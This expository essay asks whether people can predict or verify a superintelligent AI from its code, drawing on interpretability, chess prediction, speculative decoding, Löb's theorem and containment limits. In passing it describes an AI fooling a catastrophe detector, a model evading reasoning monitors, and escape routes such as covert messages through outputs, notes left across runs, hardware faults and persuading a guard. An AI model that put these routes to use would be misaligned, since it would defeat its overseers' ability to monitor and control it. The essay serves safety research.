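A random network has no goals or habits to discover. In trained networks, complicated relationships among many neurons can matter a lot, and ARC's algorithm ignores most of them. To handle them, it would need an explanation that specifies which ones to track. ARC hopes to build this explanation during training by updating it each time the weights change, but doesn't yet know how. One of its researchers writes that ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

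*Returning to ARC*, by the Center's new executive director, gives an example of a prediction that nobody can yet make by analysing how a model works. The language model GPT-5.6 solves most maths problems randomly generated from a simple source, but the only way to find its success rate is to run it. The director thinks a good explanation very likely exists, but sees a less than 50% chance that such explanations can be found without much more effort than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

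Even complete success might not give people an explanation they could understand. ARC expects explanations to be written in a formal language and usable only by the estimator. They might be as long as the weights and just as incomprehensible. People would get a number and have to trust the estimator that produced it.

They would also have to trust the explanation, which is a serious problem if it comes from the superintelligence. In ARC's plan, the estimator doesn't check whether an explanation is true, because the explanation comes from a program that ARC designed to monitor the training. ARC thinks that checking would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the weights, which would be hopeless for a model with hundreds of billions of them.

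Under standard cryptographic assumptions, code can also have properties that no reader with realistic computing power can detect. ARC again proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. People who received a superintelligence's finished code wouldn't have that record, especially if the superintelligence had rewritten itself since anyone last trained it.

The estimate also relies on ARC's detector to recognise a catastrophe, and a network smarter than the detector might find outputs that fool it. The average depends on which inputs people expect, too. ARC is willing to learn about those by sampling, on the grounds that nature hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone. That seems reasonable for requests for homework help, but a superintelligence would influence many of the situations it later faced.

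An average over inputs also doesn't predict a single decision. A superintelligence that would seize something in one situation out of 10¹⁸ is very unlikely to do so on a random input, but it is certain to do so if that situation arises. The average wouldn't help someone predict its choice in that situation, and they might still have to run the code.

### Short proofs and loose bounds

ARC's estimates can be wrong because they rely on unproved assumptions, such as independence. Jason Gross and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick out the largest of several numbers, and proved lower limits on how often the networks were right.

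The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. If each input is four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Checking every input quickly becomes impossible for larger networks. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once by using some knowledge of how the network works, such as that it gives more weight to larger numbers.

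Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, so the proven accuracy of a network that was nearly always right could be much lower than its actual accuracy. Proofs based on a more faithful account of how the network worked gave tighter bounds, so understanding the code had a measurable benefit.

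Much of the looseness came from small errors in the weights that followed no pattern. Suppose a network's answer includes 100 such errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is wrong only if they add up to more than 50 in the wrong direction. If the errors are independent, their total is usually within 20 of zero, so the network is almost never wrong. But a short proof that doesn't work through the combinations has to allow for a total of 100, so it can't show that the network is ever right. An estimator that assumed independence would get very close to the true accuracy. It would be badly wrong about a network whose designer had made the errors all push in the wrong direction on the few inputs that mattered, but the proof would still hold.

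## How well do weaker predictors foresee stronger agents in practice?

The imitation argument rules out only perfect prediction of a stronger agent, so a weaker predictor could still be right most of the time. Researchers have measured how often weaker predictors are right in chess, in language models and with a few of the world's best chess players.

### One more level of search

A chess program first looks ahead by a single move (a "ply") and picks the best option, then looks two plies ahead and picks again, continuing until its time runs out. Searching one ply deeper takes several times as much computation. If the program nearly always chose the same move at 14 plies as at 13, someone with a fraction of its computing power could predict its move.

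In the late 1990s, researchers let chess programs search unusually deeply to see how often the chosen move changed. Hyatt and Newborn (1997) ran Crafty on 347 positions and concluded that deeper search would probably keep making programs significantly stronger. Heinz (1998) removed duplicates, leaving 343 positions, and repeated the experiment with DarkThought. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, each additional ply still changed the chosen move in about 16% of searches for both programs.

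Heinz published the counts in three parts: *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. Added together, they give these rates for DarkThought:

| Depth in plies | Choice differs from the previous depth | Choice is a move that no shallower search preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.1% | 12.5% |
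| 10 | 24.2% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 16.6% | 7.0% |
| 14 | 13.7% | 4.7% |

Someone who had run the search to 13 plies could therefore predict the 14-ply choice in about 86% of positions. A list of every move that any shallower search chose would have included the 14-ply choice in 95% of positions, though it might have contained several moves.

Predicting from further back is harder. If the changes were independent and never went back to an earlier choice, the move chosen at 10 plies would still be the choice at 14 in only about half of positions. The true figure is probably higher, because some changes go back. Heinz explains that a return to an earlier choice typically happens when several good moves have nearly equal scores and keep changing rank. In those positions you could guess the wrong move and still be right about who is winning.

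These experiments closely resemble the situation of a reader who has an agent's code but a slower computer. The shallow search uses the same program as the deep one and judges positions the same way, so the only difference is that it has less computing time.

Heinz found no clear sign that changes of best move would die out beyond 14 plies. Steenhuisen (2005) later ran Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster for positions nearer the end of the game. How much this helps a predictor depends on how fast the chance falls. Suppose it is 14% at one depth. If it halves with each further ply, you can expect only 0.14 more changes per position, however deep the program goes. If it falls by a tenth with each ply, you can expect about 1.3, and a shallow search would be a poor guide to a very deep one.

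The rate also varies by position and by program. Guid and Bratko (2007) tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The benefit of searching deeper depended on how good the position was for either side and on how well the program judged positions without searching.

### A network that does not search

A predictor can also learn from the stronger agent's past answers instead of searching. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish score every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. A neural network trained on these 15 billion scores learned to estimate a move's score without looking ahead. It predicts Stockfish's choice by scoring all the legal moves and picking the one with the highest score.

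The largest network, with 270 million weights, picked Stockfish's move 69.4% of the time on positions from games played a month later. A network with 9 million weights did so 64.2% of the time, so making the network 30 times larger added only about five percentage points. Nearly 15% of the test positions, mostly from early in the game, had also appeared in training. Even if the largest network got all of those right, it was still right on about 64% of the others.

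If the network matches Stockfish's choice on 69.4% of moves and its errors are independent, its chance of matching 40 moves in a row is about one in two million. Some of the misses were also serious mistakes. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating against people online, but in a tournament among programs it was rated about 400 points below Stockfish. A player rated 400 points below an opponent usually scores about 9% of the available points.

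Giving Stockfish more time did not make it harder to predict. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues let it spend up to ten times as long on each move and trained a new network on each set of answers. The networks matched its choice 62.2% of the time at the shortest setting and 63.0% at the longest. This shows that an agent can become more capable without becoming less predictable, at least over a narrow range and for a predictor trained on its answers. The result is consistent with Vinge's Principle, since no network came close to perfect prediction.

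The network chooses a move in about 57 milliseconds, while Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to score all the options. But scoring the training positions took about 8,680 days of Stockfish's computing time, or nearly 24 years on a single processor. The network would have to choose moves in about 500 million positions to save that much time, and even more counting the time spent training it.

That trade-off makes sense for someone who wants billions of predictions about similar positions, but not for someone who wants to predict a few unusual decisions by a superintelligence. The second person would first have to run the superintelligence on a huge number of other situations, and the network might still be wrong about a situation unlike any of those.

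### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

People can learn from a stronger agent's answers too. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't already know.

The researchers used AlphaZero's internal activity, which requires access to its weights. In a given position, AlphaZero considers many lines of play and prefers one. They looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. If the same pattern separated good lines from bad in other positions, they treated it as a possible concept and used those positions as examples.

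They then tested each concept on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They looked for one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the example positions but could learn to do better. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For those that passed, a little practice on the examples could improve the weaker version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would.

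*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, reports a test of four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. They first tried to solve puzzles whose solutions were AlphaZero's moves. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, including its predicted lines of play, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

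| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The puzzles were unusually hard because they came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The grandmasters would probably agree with AlphaZero much more often in ordinary positions. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the second round, or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues regard the study only as a proof of concept.

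This is still a rare case in which access to an agent's weights seems to have helped people predict its choices. The researchers used the weights to choose which examples to show the grandmasters, who never looked at the weights themselves but had enough skill to learn from the examples. One grandmaster described an idea as "useful" but "not natural", so he or she could see its merit after being shown it. People might not recognise a superintelligence's best strategies as good even after seeing them.

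### Guessing a language model's next word

Companies that run large language models routinely use small models to predict them, because it makes the large ones faster. The method, speculative decoding, works as follows:

1. A small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The large model checks all the guesses at once, which takes little longer than producing one token.
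3. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The draft model then continues from there.

If the draft model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*. With a suitable rule for replacing rejected tokens, the finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

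In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias used a model with 77 million weights to guess the next tokens of a model with 11 billion. When translating English into German, the large model accepted about 75% of the guesses if it always chose its most likely token, and 62% if it sampled from its probabilities. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a higher acceptance rate of 85% to 90% for an extra part of the model that guesses one token further ahead. But this part works from the main model's internal activity, so the main model has already done most of the computation.

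High accuracy on single tokens doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of long texts. If a predictor guesses each token correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of matching 100 tokens in a row is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. At 90%, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors aren't independent, since some passages are much easier to guess than others.

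The large model also corrects each of the draft model's mistakes before the next guess. A reader trying to foresee an agent's actions wouldn't have this help, and without it, one wrong word could send the rest of the prediction in a different direction. The acceptance rate therefore measures how well a small model predicts one step ahead while the large model is running.

Predicting the kind of answer a superintelligence will give, such as whether it will admit to breaking a promise, could be much easier than predicting every word, but token acceptance rates don't show how much easier.

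### Models that predict models

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested predictions of this less detailed kind by asking language models how a model would respond to a prompt, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same information to predict the first model's behaviour.

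Every model predicted itself more accurately than other models predicted it, and chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* < 0.01). If a model could rely only on its training examples, it should have had no consistent advantage in predicting itself. Binder and colleagues also trained pairs of models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 70B, to predict each other. Each of these two predicted itself better than the other predicted it, so the advantage can't simply have come from one model being more capable.

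The researchers took this as evidence that models have some access to facts about themselves that don't appear in their training examples. A model might, for instance, work out its answer internally and then report one feature of it. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald disputed how far such self-knowledge extends in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Both results can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues only asked questions.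 Self-knowledge may need training, or it may exist only for some kinds of behaviour.

A stronger model given many examples of a weaker model's behaviour still predicted that behaviour less accurately than the weaker model did, which is discouraging for anyone trying to foresee a superintelligence. But neither model had access to the other's weights, so these experiments don't measure how much a predictor could gain from reading another agent's code, or from running it, which would remove the need to guess from examples.

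### Running the same code twice

Running an agent's code may not reproduce its choice exactly, even without random sampling. Engineers can set a language model to always choose its most likely token, but many systems have still given different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher, and every later token may then be different.

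In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the group. The answer you get can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Researchers gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the parts of the software that caused the differences so that they always add numbers in the same order, however many requests are processed together.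 With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

So engineers can make a model's output repeatable, though the model then runs more slowly. To predict an agent's exact choice, a reader may need the software that does the arithmetic as well as the weights, and perhaps the same kind of hardware. A small rounding difference is unlikely to change the choice when one option is clearly better than the rest, but it could determine whether a superintelligence keeps a promise if it is almost indifferent between keeping and breaking it.

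### What OpenAI could learn about its own model

Developers are best placed to predict a model from its code because they have its weights, its software and enough computing power to run it as often as they like. They can also study how training changed it. OpenAI had all of these advantages with GPT-6 Astra.

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it described the model as less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warned that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, though the evidence came mostly from tests in which researchers had told Astra to.

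OpenAI found no sign of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a hint that the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It was still investigating what the findings meant for monitoring more capable models. So even a company with the weights relied largely on running the model to find out whether it could evade a monitor. Such tests show what a model can do when told to, but not how often it would do it unprompted.

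## Can a weaker reasoner approve a stronger one without knowing its choices?

Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would play against Kasparov, but they had good reason to think it would try to win. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they relied on knowing how the program searched through possible moves and replies. They could have spotted some serious errors without being good at chess. For example, if the code had picked the moves with the lowest scores instead of the highest, anyone who understood that instruction could have seen that the program would play to lose.

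Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust or build an agent whose exact future actions you can't know. The agent can be your future self. A chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what thoughts will come, but expects them to help find a good move.

An agent that builds a more capable successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought people would probably build a less capable system that went on to create or become a superintelligence, rather than build one directly. The result would then depend on how well that system judged its successors. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that engineers could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running an entire war would be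 a different problem altogether, because the general would have far more freedom to invent strategies.

By Vinge's Principle, the builder can't work out everything its successor would do. In their abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares write that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, ignores this difficulty. They therefore reviewed a different model, in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

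### Agents that act only on proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced this model in 2013. They called the agents "tiling" agents because each one builds another like itself, as identical tiles cover a floor. The agents reason in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check any proof. An agent acts only after proving that the action meets its goal. Suppose the goal is safety, meaning that nothing in the human half of the universe gets seized.

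A builder now considers creating a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system, S. It has to prove that doing so is safe. Since it doesn't know what the successor will do, it can only make general statements that begin with phrases like "for every action". Logicians call such phrases quantifiers, and Arbital's rule is that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside them. The builder's argument would go like this:

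1. For every action the successor takes, the successor has proved in S that the action is safe. The builder can learn this from the successor's code.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

This would guarantee that every choice is safe. But the builder has to prove step 2 in S, and by Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that S can already prove safe. Step 2 adds nothing for those actions, and the builder can't establish it for any others, even if S never proves anything false.

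*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine needs before it can act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it still can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It might have a short proof that a longer proof exists, but be unable to act because the longer one would take too many steps to write out.

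### Why Löb's theorem holds

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. To see why it is true, suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P" for some statement P.

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then P". Logicians have a standard way to make sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also prove that it proves L, by checking the proof. Putting that together with what L says, S proves P. So if S proves L, then S proves P.
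3. By assumption, if S proves P, then P. So if S proves L, then P.
4. That is exactly what L says, and S can carry out all of this reasoning itself. So S proves L.
5. By step 2, S proves P.

The argument works for any statement P. If S could prove that whatever it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1".

The procrastination paradox shows how self-trust can go wrong. Suppose somebody has to press a button eventually, and an agent may take an action, including waiting a day, only after proving that the button will get pressed. Today's agent reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's agent will act only after proving the same thing. If today's agent trusts tomorrow's proofs, it can conclude that the button will get pressed, so it may wait. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

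An agent can still trust proofs in a weaker system. Suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and level 1 adds the assumption that whatever level 0 proves is true. Level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. A builder at level 5 can approve a successor at level 4, which can approve one at level 3. An agent at level 0 can't approve any successor that uses ordinary arithmetic or a stronger system.

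"Weaker" here means the system proves fewer theorems. An agent at level 4 could still think a million times faster than its builder and find much better strategies. The builder could also start at level one billion, which would allow a billion rewrites. But a superintelligence that rewrote itself every second would use those up in about 32 years, and the agreement is supposed to last 1,000 years.

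If a superintelligence used only ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem wouldn't stop people who read its code from trusting its proofs, because they could reason at level 1. The theorem is an obstacle when each version of the superintelligence has to approve another that is just as strong.

### Changing what counts as permission to act

The simplest repair is to let an agent act on "S proves that this is safe" as if it had proved the action safe itself. Weaver shows that this solves the assistant problem but fails for some general statements, because an agent can know that it could prove every case of a guarantee and still be unable to prove the guarantee. For example, S can prove that, for each candidate proof, S proves "this is not a proof of 0 = 1". If the candidate isn't a proof of 0 = 1, a mechanical check confirms that. If it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove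 that no proof of 0 = 1 exists, because that would establish its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

Weaver solves this by adding a notion of being "assertible", which roughly means having a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring P from "P is assertible". Agents then accept "it is assertible that this is safe" as permission to act, and this works for general statements too.

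Approving a successor that acts by itself is harder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, without falling below a chosen level of proving power. Weaver found them clever but "nonstandard", and offered another that is nonstandard in a similar way. Each agent must prove a sentence of the form "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the goal will be achieved", with "it is assertible that" appearing κ times. The successor's κ is one smaller than the builder's, which makes the successor's standard slightly stricter, so the builder can accept it.

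If κ were an ordinary number such as 1,000, it would reach zero after 1,000 successors. Weaver instead leaves every agent's κ without a value and adds an endless list of axioms, each saying that one agent's κ is one more than the next agent's. The list can't cause a contradiction, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and a large enough starting number satisfies those. But no ordinary whole numbers satisfy the whole list. The agents keep their full strength, but what they prove is an unspecified number of steps away from "the goal will be achieved."

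Weaver also suggests using the successor only to prove theorems and forbidding it from acting. This could mean restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. This is a much easier problem, but under the agreement in *Honorable AI*, people let the superintelligence act freely.

Another approach is to require a proof for each change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a program that can modify the rules by which it runs, provided that a small proof checker accepts a proof that the change keeps existing behaviour intact. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that "2 3 4" produces 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists. The proposer can be an untrusted language model. The checker examines an actual proof each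 time, so nobody has to assume that whatever the proposer could prove is true. But this still requires trusting the checker, and a proof that old behaviour will continue doesn't show that the new behaviour is safe.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities might not need to be certain of its successor's reasoning. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but this didn't immediately produce a theory of trust. Soares and Fallenstein reported a year later that early probabilistic logics faced many similar obstacles.

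Researchers at MIRI then developed "reflective oracles", which let agents that reason with probabilities form consistent beliefs about agents like themselves. Abram Demski explains in *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, that this approach assumes an agent can foresee the output of any computation, including its own. No real computer could provide such an oracle. The assumption also removes the difficulty that Vingean reflection is about, because it is easy to trust an agent if you can foresee everything it will do.

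Logical induction, the market-based method that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced, runs on an ordinary computer, though extremely slowly. Their reasoner can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but on day *n* it can estimate the probability that no proof of up to 2*ⁿ* symbols leads to a contradiction. This probability approaches 100% as *n* grows. The reasoner also learns to trust its later self. On the assumption that it will give a statement a probability above 90% next month, it already considers that statement at least about 90% likely. It doesn't need to know what calculations it will have done by then, so this is a form of Vingean reflection.

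In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for an agent that must decide early whether to make a permanent change to itself. Logical induction also covers only beliefs, and an agent needs a way to choose actions too. Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents that make decisions using logical induction, and hopes to improve on that result.

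### Would an agent choose to change itself?

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. If it has no such reason, its properties "tile", including any that make it safe. They don't require the agent to prove that each action is safe.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means that each agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. It is easy to prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all situations in one huge calculation and its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But this agent has already worked out all its future choices, so it never has to trust an agent it can't predict.

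The more interesting theorem is about an agent that decides on one response at a time. The agent knows the rule that will produce its later choices, but not the choices themselves. The proof assumes, among other things, that a modification can change only a single response and can't lead to more modifications. It also assumes "Faith in Joint Argmax", which roughly requires the agent to value its own future choice at least as highly as the best choice it could force on itself now.

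Some assumption like this is necessary. Suppose an agent expects a dispute next year. It assigns a value of 60 to forcing its later self to negotiate, but only 55 to leaving its later self free, because its later self might misjudge the situation. The agent will then prefer to modify itself. The theorem rules out such cases by assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say that it almost violates the principle they wanted to respect.

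Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, the 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* drops the special class of self-modifying actions that always succeed and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to undervalue its future choice by an amount ε. With this change, the original proof shows that a modification can look at most ε better to the agent than leaving itself alone. The paper also argues that, under further conditions, a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero.

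An agent's average error can shrink to zero while it continues to make serious errors. An agent that misjudges itself badly on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has made only seven such errors by day one million. A low average doesn't prevent one of those errors from leading to a rewrite that removes the agent's commitment to the agreement.

Demski also thinks researchers could completely solve tiling between AIs without learning much about when people can trust an AI. An agent that has no reason to change itself will keep bad goals as reliably as good ones, so people would still have to find out which goals it started with.

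### People trust each other without proofs

Löb's theorem may not matter outside logic. People aren't formal systems, and they trust doctors, pilots and business partners with important decisions without proving anything about them. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and hoped the lessons would carry over.

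Proofs about the physical world are also less certain than they look. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that they are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because an agent has to assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. For instance, a superintelligence might prove that a new power line won't harm anyone, but base the proof on a map that leaves out a village.

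Some researchers have moved away from proofs for such reasons. In the discussion under *seeking collaborators*, one had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because results based on probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. The same commenter thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that every action is safe. Researchers have also tried to turn Löb's theorem to the agents' advantage, for example by having programs use it to cooperate. But *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents whose trust in their successors depends on the order in which they consider their options. The trust fails if they have to consider a disastrous option too early, so this approach is a poor foundation.

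*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle extends beyond agents that write proofs to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists and computer scientists use. The problem comes from assuming that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, know what they believe, and can form sentences about themselves. People don't fit this description well, since nobody sees every consequence of their beliefs. That may be how they avoid the problem, but it doesn't mean a superintelligence should check its successors the same way.

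Other kinds of reasoner might avoid this problem for better reasons. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its estimates as it receives new arguments. If it learns that a good argument for a higher estimate exists, it might raise the estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how such an estimator would work.

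The better reply to the doubt is that informal trust depends on shared motives and a track record. You trust a pilot partly because pilots are people, who don't want to crash any more than you do, and partly because airlines have flown millions of flights and investigated the failures. A superintelligence might share none of your fears, and nobody could have a record of its behaviour in situations that no earlier agent could bring about. Even where a record exists, agents can make it misleading. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page about research he supervises, Demski points out that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately.

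A superintelligence that relies on informal judgment to approve its successors also has to judge correctly many times in a row. Suppose each version is 99.9% likely to be right when it judges that the next will keep the agreement, and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without a mistake is about 37%. A person can be content with 99.9% confidence in a business partner because few people depend on a chain of 1,000 partners, each chosen by the one before.

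It is possible to trust a program without a proof, a track record, or any similarity to it. Deep Blue's programmers trusted a program that was nothing like a person, and their reasons would have applied before it had played any games. They could do this because they had written its search and knew what each part was for. But a neural network's weights come from training, and nobody can yet identify the ones that make it try to keep a promise.

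## Which guarantees can be checked when the choices cannot be foreseen?

Some guarantees can be checked without understanding a neural network's weights. Suppose a network controls a valve in a dam by producing a number, where −1 means fully closed and 1 means fully open. Nobody can foresee the number, but an engineer can add two instructions after the network, one that replaces any number above 1 with 1 and one that replaces any number below −1 with −1. Every number that reaches the valve should then lie between −1 and 1, whatever the network does. Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles such questions for all programs, but the question is easy to answer for this one because of the instructions the engineer added.

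Even two instructions need careful reading. Computers represent the result of dividing zero by zero with a special value called "not a number", which tests as neither above 1 nor below −1. If the network produced that value, neither instruction would change it, and it would reach the valve. A third instruction can replace it with 0. A reader can find this flaw and confirm the repair without knowing anything about the network.

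The repaired guarantee limits only a number, though, so it doesn't protect the people downstream from floods. Opening the valve fully in a wet week could flood the valley without breaking the limit. The engineer could also limit how far the valve moves each hour, which would prevent a sudden flood but not a slow one. The number can carry messages too, because a standard 32-bit number has about two billion possible values between −1 and 1, enough to encode any six-letter word for someone who can read the exact value.

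### Limits on computation and access

An engineer can limit an agent's computation by running the agent inside a program that counts its steps and stops it after, say, a trillion. The limit is guaranteed only if the agent can't alter the counter or use another computer. It also covers only one run, so an agent that can leave notes for its next run can continue the same plan for as long as people keep starting it.

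Limits on access work in a similar way. The operating system can refuse every request to use the network or change files outside one folder. The reader has to trust the operating system, but people have proved a good deal about small ones. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. Their proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

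Hardware doesn't always behave as a proof assumes. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip many thousands of times. A correct proof about an operating system wouldn't have prevented this, because the proof assumed that memory changes only when a program writes to it. A superintelligence might know of other physical effects that no description of a chip includes, or it might persuade a guard to plug in a cable.

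### An answer you can check but not foresee

These limits leave the agent's choice within them unpredictable. Cryptographers have a cleaner example of a result that is very hard to foresee and easy to check. Sur (2021), in *Two Sequential Squaring Verifiable Delay Function*, describes a verifiable delay function as one that takes a set amount of step-by-step work to calculate but that others can verify efficiently. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring:

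*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

"Mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. To get *y*, you start with *x* and square it *T* times, keeping only the remainder after each squaring. With *x* = 3, *N* = 77 and *T* = 10, the results are 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4, so *y* is 4. In practice, *N* has over 600 digits, and the results don't start repeating in any practical amount of time. Extra processors barely help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. At a million squarings per second, a trillion of them take about 11.6 days.

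Anyone who knows the factors of *N* can take a shortcut. Since 77 = 7 × 11, you can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4. Then *y* is the remainder when 3⁴ = 81 is divided by 77, which is 4, and finding it takes two squarings instead of ten. The agent should therefore never choose *N*, because it could multiply two primes and would then know the factors.

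Benjamin Wesolowski published a method in 2018 for checking *y* without the factors:

1. The agent announces *y*.
2. The reader picks a large prime number, ℓ, at random.
3. The agent divides 2^*T* by ℓ, which gives a quotient *q* and a remainder *s*. It sends the reader *z* = *x*^*q* mod *N*.
4. The reader calculates *s*, which is quick, and accepts *y* if *z*^ℓ × *x*^*s* leaves the remainder *y* after dividing by *N*.

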